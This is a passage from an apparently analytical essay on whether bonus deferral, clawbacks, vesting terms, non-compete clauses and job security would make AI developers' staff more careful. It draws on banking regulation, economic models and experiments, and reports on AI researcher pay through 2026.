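If the bank instead holds the bonus for three years and cancels it if a failure surfaces, the banker has a 2.5% chance (5% × 50%) of losing it, and the expected penalty is $25,000. Deferring the bonus for six years raises the chance to 3.75% (5% × 75%) and the expected penalty to $37,500. Even if the bank could wait until every failure had surfaced, the expected penalty would be only $50,000.

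In theory, a clawback can have the same effect. If the bank pays after three years but can reclaim the money until the end of the sixth, the expected penalty is again $37,500. But if the bank recovers only half of what it claims in those last three years, the expected penalty falls to $31,250. Deferral avoids this problem because the bank has not yet paid out the money.

Delaying a bonus makes it worth less to the banker, as the loan officers showed. The last column of the table assumes that the banker discounts future money by 10% a year, so $1.10 next year is worth $1 now. It also assumes that half of the remaining failures surface with every additional three years.

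| Years of deferral | Failures surfaced by then | Expected penalty | Its value to the banker today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | $25,000 | $18,800 |
| 6 | 75% | $37,500 | $21,200 |
| 10 | 90% | $45,000 | $17,400 |

Extending the deferral from three years to six increases the penalty by 50% but its value today by only 13%. Deferring the bonus for ten years gives this banker less reason to be careful than deferring it for three.

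### When a deferral rule backfires

The calculation so far assumes that the rest of the contract stays fixed. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, argue that regulators mistakenly assume the same. The bank's stockholders set the contract, and they may want staff to take excessive risks if they expect a bailout to cover part of the loss. A rule about the timing of bonuses doesn't change what they want, and they can respond by enlarging the bonus or turning some of it into salary. In a summary of their argument, Hoffmann and colleagues cite 2018 work by Colonnello and others as evidence that banks do make such adjustments.

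Moving pay from bonus to salary can easily cancel the benefit of a longer deferral. Suppose a regulator lengthens deferral from three years to six, and the bank responds by moving $400,000 of the $1 million bonus into salary. The banker's expected penalty then falls from $25,000 to $22,500.

In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, nobody else can observe how much care a manager takes, but that care lowers the chance that the bank fails for years afterwards. The stockholders choose how much care to pay for through the manager's contract. A rule that defers pay forces them to write a more expensive contract. The bank becomes safer if the rule adds more to the cost of contracts that bring little care than to the cost of those that bring a lot.

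If the manager has a good offer elsewhere, the bank's whole pay package must match its value. The stockholders then get more care by paying later, when the bank's survival is better evidence that the manager was careful. Suppose they would pay $1 million after two years for ordinary care, or a bonus after four years for great care. A rule requiring bonuses to be deferred for at least three years doesn't affect the four-year contract. But a manager who discounts by 10% a year will want $1.1 million after three years in place of $1 million after two, so ordinary care now costs $100,000 more. Great care becomes relatively cheaper, and the stockholders choose more of it. Hoffmann and colleagues find that moderate deferral reliably helps only when an outside offer determines the value of the manager's pay in this way.

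In the model, however, a long enough deferral always reduces the manager's care, whatever the manager could earn elsewhere. Stockholders usually have to pay a larger bonus to get great care, and a larger bonus costs more to delay. If ordinary care takes a bonus of $1 million and great care takes $3 million, making the manager wait another two years adds about $210,000 to the cost of the smaller bonus and $630,000 to the cost of the larger one. The stockholders may then settle for less care. If the manager has only poor outside offers, even a moderate deferral rule can increase or reduce care, depending on how quickly the bank's record reveals whether the manager was careful.

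Adding a clawback rule for bonuses doesn't help much in this model. Stockholders who must wait four years to pay a bonus will already make it depend on the bank surviving those four years, since they will know by then whether it has. When managers have good outside offers, stockholders also shift some of the bonus into salary, which a clawback rule could prevent only if it covered salaries too.

Hoffmann and colleagues would therefore begin with capital requirements, which make stockholders provide more of the bank's funding themselves. Stockholders with more to lose have their own reasons to write prudent contracts, and they know more about their staff than a regulator does. The argument is persuasive about the direction of these effects, but it comes from a model in which stockholders fully control pay and understand its consequences, and a regulator can't use it to work out how many years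 are too many.

For AI developers, the model somewhat supports moderate deferral of pay, because the most sought-after researchers have excellent outside offers. It also implies that governments would do better to make companies pay for more of the harm they cause, through liability or compulsory insurance, than to start with staff contracts.

### The British, European and American rules

British bonus rules apply to "material risk-takers", the bank staff whose decisions can noticeably affect the whole firm's risk. Hoffmann and colleagues note that Barclays alone had 1,746 of them in its 2020 report. At that time, banks had to defer these employees' bonuses for three to seven years, and the bonuses could be clawed back for seven to ten. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), the rules are meant to align the incentives of these staff with the long-term interests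 of the firm and ultimately of the British economy.

That policy statement also made the rules much looser. All material risk-takers now have the same minimum deferral period of four years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, and banks with calendar-year pay cycles had to adopt the new rules from January 2026. Previously, higher-paid senior managers waited up to seven years for their deferred bonuses and then had to keep them for another six to twelve months, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. The regulators had first proposed five years for senior bankers.

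Senior managers can also start receiving deferred pay after one year rather than three, according to FStech's *Bank of England halves banker bonus deferral to four years*. The earlier start matters as much as the shorter deferral period. If the bank defers all of the $1 million bonus and pays it in five equal instalments in years three to seven, as the old rules allowed, the expected penalty is about $33,400. The new rules allow four equal instalments in years one to four, which reduces the penalty to about $21,000. That is less than the penalty if the bank paid the whole bonus after three years.

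Sam Woods, who runs the Prudential Regulation Authority, said the change would cut red tape without bringing back the reckless pay that contributed to the crisis. Shamsee, Loxley and colleagues (2025), lawyers who advise on these rules, say the reasons for it included helping banks attract and keep key staff and supporting British competitiveness and growth. If Hoffmann and colleagues are right that long deferral backfires, seven years may have been too long anyway. But competition for staff was part of the case for loosening the rules, and it would put the same pressure on any rule for AI developers.

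A&O Shearman reports that banks may apply some of the changes to unvested awards from earlier years. A banker who made a decision in 2023 may therefore receive the bonus under easier terms than those that applied at the time. Staff who expect such a change have less reason to take the original waiting period seriously.

Since 2014 the European Union has capped bankers' bonuses at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if stockholders agree. A cap shrinks the reward for a gamble that succeeds, but it also encourages banks to raise salaries, which they can't cancel later. Suppose a banker has a salary of $200,000 and a bonus of $1 million. With stockholder approval, the bank can pay the same total as a $400,000 salary and an $800,000 bonus. The expected penalty under three years' deferral then falls from $25,000 to $20,000. Britain applied the cap as an EU member and abolished it in 2023.

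In the United States, section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required six federal agencies to prohibit bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies proposed rules in 2011 and 2016, and four of them did so again in 2024, but they had not adopted a final rule by the start of 2025. The 2016 version would have made senior executives at the largest institutions wait at least four years for 60% of their yearly bonuses.

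A different part of the same law already affects some AI developers. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, to recover executives' bonuses that were based on accounts the company later had to correct. A company that released a dangerous model but reported its profits accurately would not have to recover any bonuses under this rule.

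It is hard to tell whether the bank pay rules made banks safer. Regulators raised capital requirements in the same years, and a bank that survives a decade without a crisis may have been careful or lucky. Apart from the evidence that banks adjust the rest of the contract, the best test of deferral here is the Indian experiment, which used a three-month delay and payments of a few dollars.

### What a rule for AI developers would need

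A regulator that wanted to copy these rules for AI developers would first have to decide what triggers the loss of pay. Bank failures and bad loans are easy to see. For an AI model, the trigger could be a serious injury or crime that investigators trace to it, or a finding that the company broke its own safety policy. The second trigger could apply before anyone is hurt, but it would also give the people who write the policy a reason to make it vague.

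Someone also has to decide whether to cancel an executive's pay. A board that answers to stockholders will readily do so when the executive lost the company money, but it has much less reason to punish one whose release earned a large profit and hurt only outsiders. For that kind of harm, a court or regulator would probably have to decide.

The form of the deferred pay matters too. Most AI staff with large fortunes hold them in company stock. If a disaster destroys the company, cancelling that stock adds no penalty because it is already worthless. Even a strict clawback on Lehman executives' unsold shares would have taken nothing more from them when the bank failed in September 2008. To add a penalty, the company would have to put cash or government bonds into an account that its creditors can't reach. Cancelling stock works better when the company survives a disaster that harms outsiders,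 because the stock still has value.

Deferred pay must also be large enough. In the release example, an employee must stand to lose $35 for every dollar they could gain, assuming the harm always surfaces before the company pays out. If only three-quarters of disasters surface in time, the figure rises to about $47, and if only half do, to about $71. A clawback cannot take more than the person received. Under the three-year pattern, $5 million in deferred pay would therefore be enough only if the person stood to gain no more than about $70,000 from a successful release. Many senior researchers would gain more than that from a 1% rise in their stock.

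Deferral and clawback therefore suit medium-scale harms, such as a model that helps criminals empty people's bank accounts. Victims would notice within months, the company would still exist, and the people who approved the release might still have millions of dollars in unpaid bonuses. After a catastrophe on the scale that worries many AI researchers, there may be no court to order repayment and nobody to collect it. The prospect of losing a bonus will not deter an executive who expects that outcome.

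## The contest for AI researchers since 2025

Competition for staff helped loosen Britain's rules on bankers' pay, and it has changed contracts at AI developers much faster. In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to hire senior people from rival developers. His offers ran to hundreds of millions of dollars each, and a few reached $1 billion. Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT, as Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. That August, OpenAI gave some of its research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, a few worth millions, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Both accounts rely on the Wall Street Journal.

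OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, or $6 billion in total. That average was about 34 times the typical figure at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public, though a few very large packages could pull it well above what most OpenAI employees receive. Stock pay was on course to equal 46% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with about 6% at the other companies. OpenAI told investors that it expected stock pay to grow by about $3 billion a year until 2030.

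About 600 of these employees sold a total of $6.6 billion in stock in an October 2025 tender offer, according to the Chinese business outlet 36氪 (*还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元*, 2026). Around 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the rest averaged about $8.3 million. Only people who had held their stock for two years could sell. 36氪 says this excluded everyone who joined after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but anyone who had held stock since October 2023 would have qualified.

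Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold $14 billion of stock in the five years to June 2026. OpenAI had held at least eight stock sales, which brought its employees more than $9 billion, and was planning another. By October 2026 it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing.

Offers may have kept rising. In November 2026, 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* repeated an unverified podcast claim by the investor Jason Calacanis that a new computer science graduate had been offered $40 million of stock over four years. That would be nearly seven times OpenAI's 2025 average.

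### The end of OpenAI's vesting cliff

New hires at most American technology companies wait a year for the first 25% of their stock grant, as Walker (2025) explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. OpenAI cut this waiting period, known as a vesting cliff, from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would remove it. Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer.

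Suppose a new hire receives $6 million of stock over four years, vesting at $125,000 a month. The table shows how much they keep if they lose their job, assuming the share price doesn't change.

| Months worked | With a 12-month cliff | With a 6-month cliff | With no cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0 | $0 | $375,000 |
| 9 | $0 | $1,125,000 | $1,125,000 |
| 15 | $1,875,000 | $1,875,000 | $1,875,000 |

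Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that ending the vesting restriction was meant to encourage new employees to take risks. The Wall Street Journal's account, quoted in Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), adds that they could do so without fear of losing their jobs before they received any stock.

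None of these reports specifies which risks Simo had in mind. The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* describes an attempt to make staff more willing to take risks, while GMX's *OpenAI ‘ends new hire vesting restriction’* describes a reduction in new hires' own risk of being let go with nothing. The two accounts are compatible if she meant research risk, since a new hire who fears dismissal will avoid projects that might fail. The coverage doesn't suggest that OpenAI wanted staff to take more risks with other people's safety.

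However, under the contract, a new hire fired for skipping a safety test keeps as much stock as one fired over a failed experiment. The change also protects someone who spends their fourth month arguing against a release and is fired for it, so it lowers the financial risk of being cautious as well as of being bold.

How much the change reassures people depends on their outside options. Someone who loses their job after nine months now keeps $1,125,000 of the grant but still forfeits the other $4,875,000. If rivals want to hire them, they can probably replace that future stock with a new grant, so the change removes the main loss they faced. Someone without a good offer elsewhere still has a lot to lose. Whether job security makes people experiment more is a separate question, which research funders have tested more directly.

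Recruitment may explain the change better than any theory of risk-taking. Nusca attributes the change to competition for talent. A job that pays stock from the start is more attractive to someone choosing between several developers, but it is also easier to leave.

### Bonuses that pick out talent

Competition for staff can lead a company to write worse contracts than it would like. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015) shows how this can happen when employers can't tell which applicants are talented. Employees in the paper's model do some work that the employer can measure and some that it can't, such as helping colleagues or making long-term investments. They do the unmeasured work only because they care about it, and a larger bonus for measured work makes them put less effort into the unmeasured work (the multitasking problem).

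Suppose a talented researcher makes ten improvements to a model each year and an ordinary one makes five. A developer pays everyone $600,000 plus $40,000 per improvement, so the talented researcher earns $1 million and the ordinary one $800,000. A rival offers $200,000 plus $90,000 per improvement. The talented researcher would earn $1.1 million there and the ordinary one $650,000, so only the talented one moves.

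The rival has attracted the talented researcher without having to know who was talented. But if that researcher checks a colleague's safety test instead of making one improvement, they now give up $90,000 rather than $40,000.

In the model, let y be the bonus for each unit of measured work and y* the bonus that best balances the two kinds of work. Competition pushes the talented employee's bonus above y* until

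w(y*) − w(y) = (B − y)Δθ.

Here w(y) is the total value that an employee's effort creates for the employee and the company under bonus y. B is what a unit of measured work is worth to the company, and Δθ is the gap in output between a talented person and an ordinary one. The right side is what an ordinary employee would gain by taking a contract priced for someone more talented. The left side is the value that the excessive bonus wastes, which has to be large enough to deter the ordinary employee from taking that contract. Competition wastes more value when the talent gap is wider, which is worrying in a field where companies seem to think a few people are worth a hundred times as much as others.

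Bénabou and Tirole find that total welfare is highest at an intermediate level of competition. A single dominant employer gives its less talented staff too little incentive, because doing so lets it pay the talented ones less. They also note that excessive bonuses do more damage if the unmeasured work benefits people outside the company, as safety work does.

The argument depends on employers not knowing who is talented. Meta could judge Zhao's ability without a bonus scheme, so the model applies better to new graduates than to famous researchers. It also assumes that bonuses reward individual output. OpenAI's stock pays all its holders according to the company's value, so the effect would have to come through the size of each person's grant. If managers award larger grants to people who ship more, stock can work much like the bonuses in the model.

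In the simplest version of Bénabou and Tirole's model, a regulator could fix the problem by capping bonuses at y*. But they note that companies could then compete with other rewards, such as weaker clawbacks and easier terms for quitting. These may be even more wasteful than bonuses, in which case a cap can leave everyone worse off. A small tax on total pay always improves welfare in their model. OpenAI dropped its vesting cliff without any cap on bonuses, but the change shows that developers compete on the terms of leaving as well as on pay.

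### Leaving before the results are in

*Seeking Alpha* (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2016) studies managers who change employers before anyone can judge their work. At first nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which managers are talented. An untalented manager can produce high returns for a while by exposing the company to large losses later. If managers stay until a project ends, the company learns how good they are and can then give risky projects only to the talented ones. If they leave early, the company learns less about their ability from the result, because somebody else was in charge at the end.

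Suppose half of all research leaders are talented. A risky project is worth $2 million under a talented leader and $400,000 under an untalented one, while a safe project is worth $500,000 under either. Competition makes companies pay leaders whatever they expect their next project to be worth. A leader who completes a first risky project will then earn either $2 million or $500,000, with equal probability.

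Now suppose a leader leaves early, and half the time the project's result then depends on luck rather than the leader's ability. After a success, a new employer will put the chance that the leader is talented at 75% and pay $1.6 million. After a failure, it will put the chance at 25% and pay $800,000.

Leaving lowers the leader's average pay from $1.25 million to $1.2 million but makes the worst outcome much better. If the leader thinks halving their pay is as bad as doubling it is good, staying is worth as much to them as a guaranteed $1 million and leaving as much as a guaranteed $1.13 million, so they leave. Even after a failure, the new employer gives them another risky project, because it is expected to bring in $800,000, more than the safe project would. Half of the people running these projects are untalented, but the companies can't identify them.

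Managers in this model change jobs because they dislike risk to their own pay. Nobody gambles deliberately, but the more the managers dislike that risk, the more risk they leave for everyone else.

If a researcher changes employer every 18 months and flaws in their work take 24 months to appear, they will work for four companies in six years and leave each one before any flaw they caused there appears. If they stayed at one company for all six years, the flaws in their first four years of work would appear while they were still there.

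Later employers could still learn about the flaws in the researcher's first year of work, which have already appeared by the time the researcher joins a third company after 36 months. But the third company would need to hear about those flaws and know who caused them. Hundreds of people may work on one AI system, and its developer has little reason to tell rivals what went wrong. The theoretical model predicts more job-hopping under these conditions, because a project's result then reveals less about each manager.

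Companies could respond by tying a manager's pay to how a project turns out after the manager leaves. Acharya and colleagues find that, in their model, this would reduce job-hopping but competing companies have no reason to do it. In a 2015 presentation of the model, they show that a cost of moving also reduces job-hopping. A vesting cliff is one such cost, at least in the first year, so OpenAI made the earliest departures cheaper by removing its cliff.

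The model was built for banks, so its central prediction, that people who change employers more often also take more risks, needs testing at AI developers. In the model, the gain from people moving to companies where they are more useful may also outweigh the harm from slower learning. Many flaws in AI models appear within days of a release, while the people responsible still work at the company. The danger is from flaws that take longer to appear, such as a weakness that criminals take two years to find.

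### When a rival's bid makes a company less stable

High pay can also create risk by raising a firm's costs. Thanassoulis (2012), in *The Case for Intervening in Bankers' Pay*, argues that when a bank bids for a banker, it raises the market rate its rivals have to pay. The larger pay bills make those rivals more likely to fail, and the bidding bank ignores this effect.

Suppose a bank earns $10 billion before pay in a good year and $5 billion in a bad one, and has $1 billion in reserve. With a salary bill of $4 billion, it can survive a bad year. If rivals' bids for staff push the bill up to $7 billion, it loses $2 billion in a bad year, more than its reserve, and fails. It would survive if half of the $7 billion were bonuses it could withhold in a bad year.

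This is why the banks in Thanassoulis's model prefer bonuses to fixed wages. He finds that a strict cap on bonuses would make banks more likely to fail, and he favours limiting the share of a bank's balance sheet that it can use for bonuses. His result is another reason to doubt the European bonus cap, which encourages banks to raise salaries.

In Thanassoulis's model, pay weakens a company by using up money that would otherwise keep it alive. When OpenAI issues stock to its staff, existing owners hold a smaller share of the company, but OpenAI keeps its cash. In a tender offer, the cash can come from outside investors. Only cash payments, such as cash bonuses or higher salaries, would weaken a developer in the way the model describes.

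Meta's offers raised costs at OpenAI, so part of the argument applies to AI developers. The argument implies a danger to the public only if higher staff costs also push a company to release AI models sooner, to bring in revenue or support its share price. This is plausible, but none of the reports on OpenAI's pay shows it happening. Of the three theoretical models, the one about early departures seems the most relevant here, because it doesn't assume individual bonuses or a company short of cash.

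### An experiment with an AI race

Competition might also affect safety more directly, if people take more risks because their rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 people recruited online. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each company chose either safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds.

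The company that went further won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. Unsafe choices also earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the rival did. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of this rose with the share of their choices that were unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The experiment supported neither hypothesis that the two researchers had registered in advance. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

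The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants copied their rivals. When both sides were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant would next choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

The result in the paper's title is weaker. When both sides had just played safe, each step a participant was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when first-round choices were left out. When a participant's own last choice had been unsafe, the effect of being ahead was significantly different, and there was little sign that a lead made them more careful.

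The rules also suggest an explanation other than fear of falling behind, because only winners and people who tied could suffer a setback. Someone sure to lose could choose unsafe development every time and collect the extra 1.4 points without risking a setback. By contrast, a real developer in second place can still release a dangerous model.

The players risked only their own points, so the experiment measured something closer to research risk than to the risk of harm to others. They also made choices for an imaginary company rather than for an employer that held their stock. Still, the copying fits the reasons Musk gave for going ahead with AI. Appeals to personal caution may achieve little if staff believe that a rival has already cut its testing.

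### When scarce staff ask for caution

Competition for researchers can also make companies safer. A researcher with three job offers can refuse to work on a release they think is dangerous, because losing their job would do them little harm. For the same reason, they can also ignore a sensible rule. Acharya and colleagues cite a 2014 model by Axelson and Bond in which the smartest workers become hard to manage because the threat of dismissal has little effect on them.

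Researchers whose skills are scarce can also choose an employer they think takes safety more seriously. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He joined Anthropic later that month to do much the same job. Lazzaro (2024) argued in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that a company's safety record might become an important advantage in recruiting. Former OpenAI executives had founded Anthropic after worrying that OpenAI was putting commercial products first.

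This kind of pressure works only if a company would lose a lot when people leave. If 20 researchers threatened to resign over a release, and replacing each of them would cost $20 million, the company would stand to lose $400 million. In the earlier example, a successful release adds $100 billion to the company's value, so executives who thought only about money would let the researchers go. The threat becomes serious if the release can't happen without them, or if their resignations would alarm customers and regulators.

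A developer may become less careful when its cautious researchers leave for a competitor. If ten cautious researchers are spread evenly across five developers, each developer has two people likely to object to a bad decision. If all ten end up at the developer with the best reputation, the other four have none. That may be a better arrangement if the safest company also leads the field and its rivals copy its methods, but one of the other four could just as easily produce a dangerous model.

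High pay may weaken this pressure too. A researcher offered $10 million more by a less careful company will turn it down only if caution is worth more than that to them. Selling stock can help, because someone with $30 million in the bank can more easily afford to choose an employer for its safety record. The tender offers have given some of OpenAI's longest-serving staff that freedom, but few of its newest staff have it.

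### Non-compete clauses and paid notice

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since 1872, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all based there. Their staff can therefore move straight to a competitor, although they must still protect their old employer's trade secrets. California employers have to rely on unvested stock and retention bonuses to keep people.

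British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if they think it is reasonable. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, had kept some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year while continuing to pay them.

With a twelve-month wait like this, the researcher in the earlier example, who leaves after 18 months, starts the next job at month 30. By then, flaws from their first six months of work have appeared, and the new employer can consider them when assigning projects. Even on full pay, the wait also makes frequent moves less attractive to anyone who wants to keep doing research.

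But the same clause applies to someone who resigns because they think a model is dangerous. They keep their salary but can't work on safety at another developer for a year, which may span several generations of models. They also lose much of the leverage that comes from being able to threaten to join a more careful rival. A government that wanted to slow job-hopping while preserving that leverage could exempt people who leave after reporting a safety problem, but someone would have to decide which reports were genuine.

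Delaying when researchers can sell their stock would restrict them less than making them stay at the company. Under a two-year rule like the one OpenAI used in October 2025, a researcher who left after 18 months could not sell their first shares until month 24, just as the first flaws appeared. For the delay to discourage dangerous work, the company would also need the right to cancel a researcher's shares if it traced a serious flaw to them. If only one developer introduced such a term, it would offer worse pay than its rivals at a time when developers are competing to make stock easier to keep.

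## Long-term research funding and academic tenure

OpenAI told its staff that removing the vesting cliff would encourage new hires to take risks. Universities and some research funders have long acted on a similar idea by giving scientists jobs for life or several years of funding with few conditions. The evidence suggests that this leads scientists to try more unusual research, especially when someone still judges their results later. There is much less evidence on whether people with this security are more careful about the safety of others.

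### A model with two methods and two years

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) identifies which contracts make people willing to try something new. In its model, a worker is employed for two periods, and each ends in success or failure. In each period the worker can use a known method, try an untried one or do no real work. The employer sees the result but not what the worker did.

Suppose each period lasts a year and the known method succeeds 60% of the time. The untried method will work either every time or never, and there is a 45% chance that it works. A researcher who uses the known method in both years can expect 1.2 successes. A researcher who starts with the untried method learns after a year whether it works, keeps it if it does and otherwise goes back to the known one. The expected number of successes is then

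0.45 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.23.

So the untried method is worth trying, even though it is more likely to fail in the first year. To put this generally, let p be the known method's chance of success, q the untried method's chance in the first year, and s its chance in the second year if it succeeded in the first. Trying it pays if

q > p − p(s − p)/(1 + s − p).

The last term is the drop in the first year's chance of success that is worth accepting to learn something. In the example, q has to be above 42.9%. Manso points out that people should accept a bigger drop if they have more years to use a discovery, or colleagues who can use it too.

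Now suppose the researcher earns the same bonus for every success, but the company fires anyone who fails in the first year. The researcher can expect 0.90 bonuses from starting with the untried method and 0.96 from sticking to the known method, so they choose the known method. Manso assumes that people earn nothing after losing the job, so this result applies less to researchers with good offers from rival developers.

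### Paying somebody to fail

Manso then looked for the cheapest contract that would get the worker to use the untried method. Suppose the known method costs the researcher $12,000 a year in effort, and someone who does no work still succeeds 20% of the time by luck. The table applies his formulas to these numbers, first with an untried method that takes the same effort and then with one that takes twice as much.

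| Result in year one, then year two | Total pay if the untried method costs $12,000 of effort a year | Total pay if it costs $24,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | $50,000 | $122,000 |
| Failure, success | $30,000 | $55,000 |
| Success, failure | $0 | $0 |
| Failure, failure | $0 | $25,000 |

Neither contract pays for a success in the first year alone, because the known method is more likely to produce one. The $30,000 for recovering from a failure keeps the researcher working in the second year. Using the known method that year raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%. This 40-point increase adds $12,000 to the researcher's expected pay, exactly enough to make up for the $12,000 of effort it takes.

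In the last column, the company pays $25,000 for failing in the first year because failure is a sign that the researcher tried something new. Of the people who start with the untried method, 55% fail in the first year, compared with 40% of those who use the known one. The large payment for two successes stops the researcher from doing nothing and collecting the $25,000.

The company has to keep its promise, though, and after a bad first year it may be tempted to fire the researcher. Manso finds that a series of one-year contracts makes it more expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get people to use the untried method. In his model, the threat of dismissal makes it cheaper to get people to work on new ideas if the main problem is that they are idle rather than too cautious.

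Manso suggests giving executives stock options that take a long time to vest, severance pay, and a lower exercise price if the shares fall early on. Critics often attack the last two as rewards for failure. Manso adds that an employer with even a rough idea of what its staff did should base part of their pay on it. This could matter at an AI developer, which can record every training run and could reward a researcher for carrying out an agreed experiment, whatever the result.

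Even a sincere promise to tolerate failure may not convince people. Manso describes how Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services and told the team in charge that 30% of its experiments should fail. Only 10% failed in the first year. The team's leader said they were still trying to sell themselves to the rest of the bank: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

### A lemonade stand

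*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in which volunteers ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They began with advice from a previous manager, who had done fairly well selling strong, expensive lemonade in the business district. They could make small changes to this recipe or move the stand. The best location was outside the school, but moving there paid off only for people who also changed the recipe and the price.

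Some volunteers received a fixed wage, some received half of their profits from all 20 rounds, and some received half of their profits from the last ten rounds only. The third scheme follows Manso's contract, because it rewards later success without penalizing early failure. In the final round, 80% of the people on this scheme were at the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those who received a share of profits from every round.

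People on the fixed wage also explored a lot, but less systematically. 55% of them kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those who would share later profits. Among people who shared profits from the start, those who disliked risk were less likely to find the best strategy.

Ederer and Manso then told other volunteers on the late-profit scheme that the game would end after ten rounds if their profits were too low. The share who found the best location fell from 80% to 45%. It was 65% when people also knew they would get a payment if the game ended early, so severance pay reversed more than half of the drop.

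The differences are large, but the volunteers earned only about $24 each for an hour's work, and nobody's career depended on the result. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists announce experiments in advance, lists a replication of the three basic schemes as ongoing.

### Biologists with time to fail

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammals. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't had good data in time for his grant renewal.

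In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso use this story to introduce a comparison of two ways of funding biology research. A typical NIH grant lasted three years, paid for a specific project and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, chose "people, not projects." It usually appointed a scientist for five years and renewed the appointment at least once, and it gave anyone it dropped two more years of funding. Scientists regarded their first review as lenient, and Azoulay and colleagues confirmed that the second depended much more on performance, which makes the arrangement close to the contract in Manso's model.

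The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still relied on ordinary grants. It gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records most resembled those of the institute's scientists. The institute's scientists went on to publish 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%.

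They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, which Azoulay and colleagues take as a sign of riskier projects. But they published 39% more papers overall, so the share of such papers hardly changed. The subjects of the papers are better evidence of exploration. Librarians gave them newer keywords than the other group's papers, and their keywords changed more after the appointment.

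The institute didn't choose its scientists at random, and it may have spotted promise that wasn't visible in their earlier publications. It also gave them generous budgets and a prestigious title, which could have attracted better students and more citations. The study therefore measures the effect of the whole package, not of patience alone. Azoulay emphasized trust, telling MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

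### Laws against unfair dismissal

Most American employers can fire people without giving a reason, but courts in various states have made exceptions over the years. One of them forbids an employer to act in bad faith, for example by firing someone to avoid paying a commission they have earned. Because states adopted these exceptions at different times, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014), in *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, could compare companies in states that had just changed their law with companies elsewhere. (Acharya also worked on the model of managers who leave before their results are in.)

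*Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* reports increases of 12.2% in patents and 18.8% in citations to them. Output also rose per employee and per dollar of research spending, which suggests that people worked harder or better on new ideas rather than companies just spending more. The bad-faith rule had a significant effect only in industries that innovate a lot.

The three economists explain this result differently from Manso. In their account, the researcher fears that the company will find an excuse not to share the gains if the project succeeds. Suppose a company has promised an engineer $1 million if a product works. Once the product works, the company no longer needs the engineer and can save $1 million by firing them. An engineer who expects this won't try very hard. A researcher at an AI developer could have a similar worry if they make a breakthrough a month before a large block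 of their stock vests.

*Labor Laws and Innovation*, an earlier study by the same economists, is closer to Manso's argument. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian compared countries that changed their dismissal laws at different times, and found more innovation where firing had become harder. They argue that such laws let a company commit itself to not punishing short-run failures. But both studies measured success by patents and citations, so a patent for a dangerous product would count as a gain.

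### What professors do after tenure

Academic tenure gives the strongest job security, but its effects are less encouraging. In *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018) studied everyone who passed through the top 50 economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. They looked for "home runs," which Mixon (2018) describes in *Do academics swing for the fences after tenure?* as papers among the 10% most cited in their year. Both the number of papers and the share that were home runs peaked at tenure and then fell for a decade.

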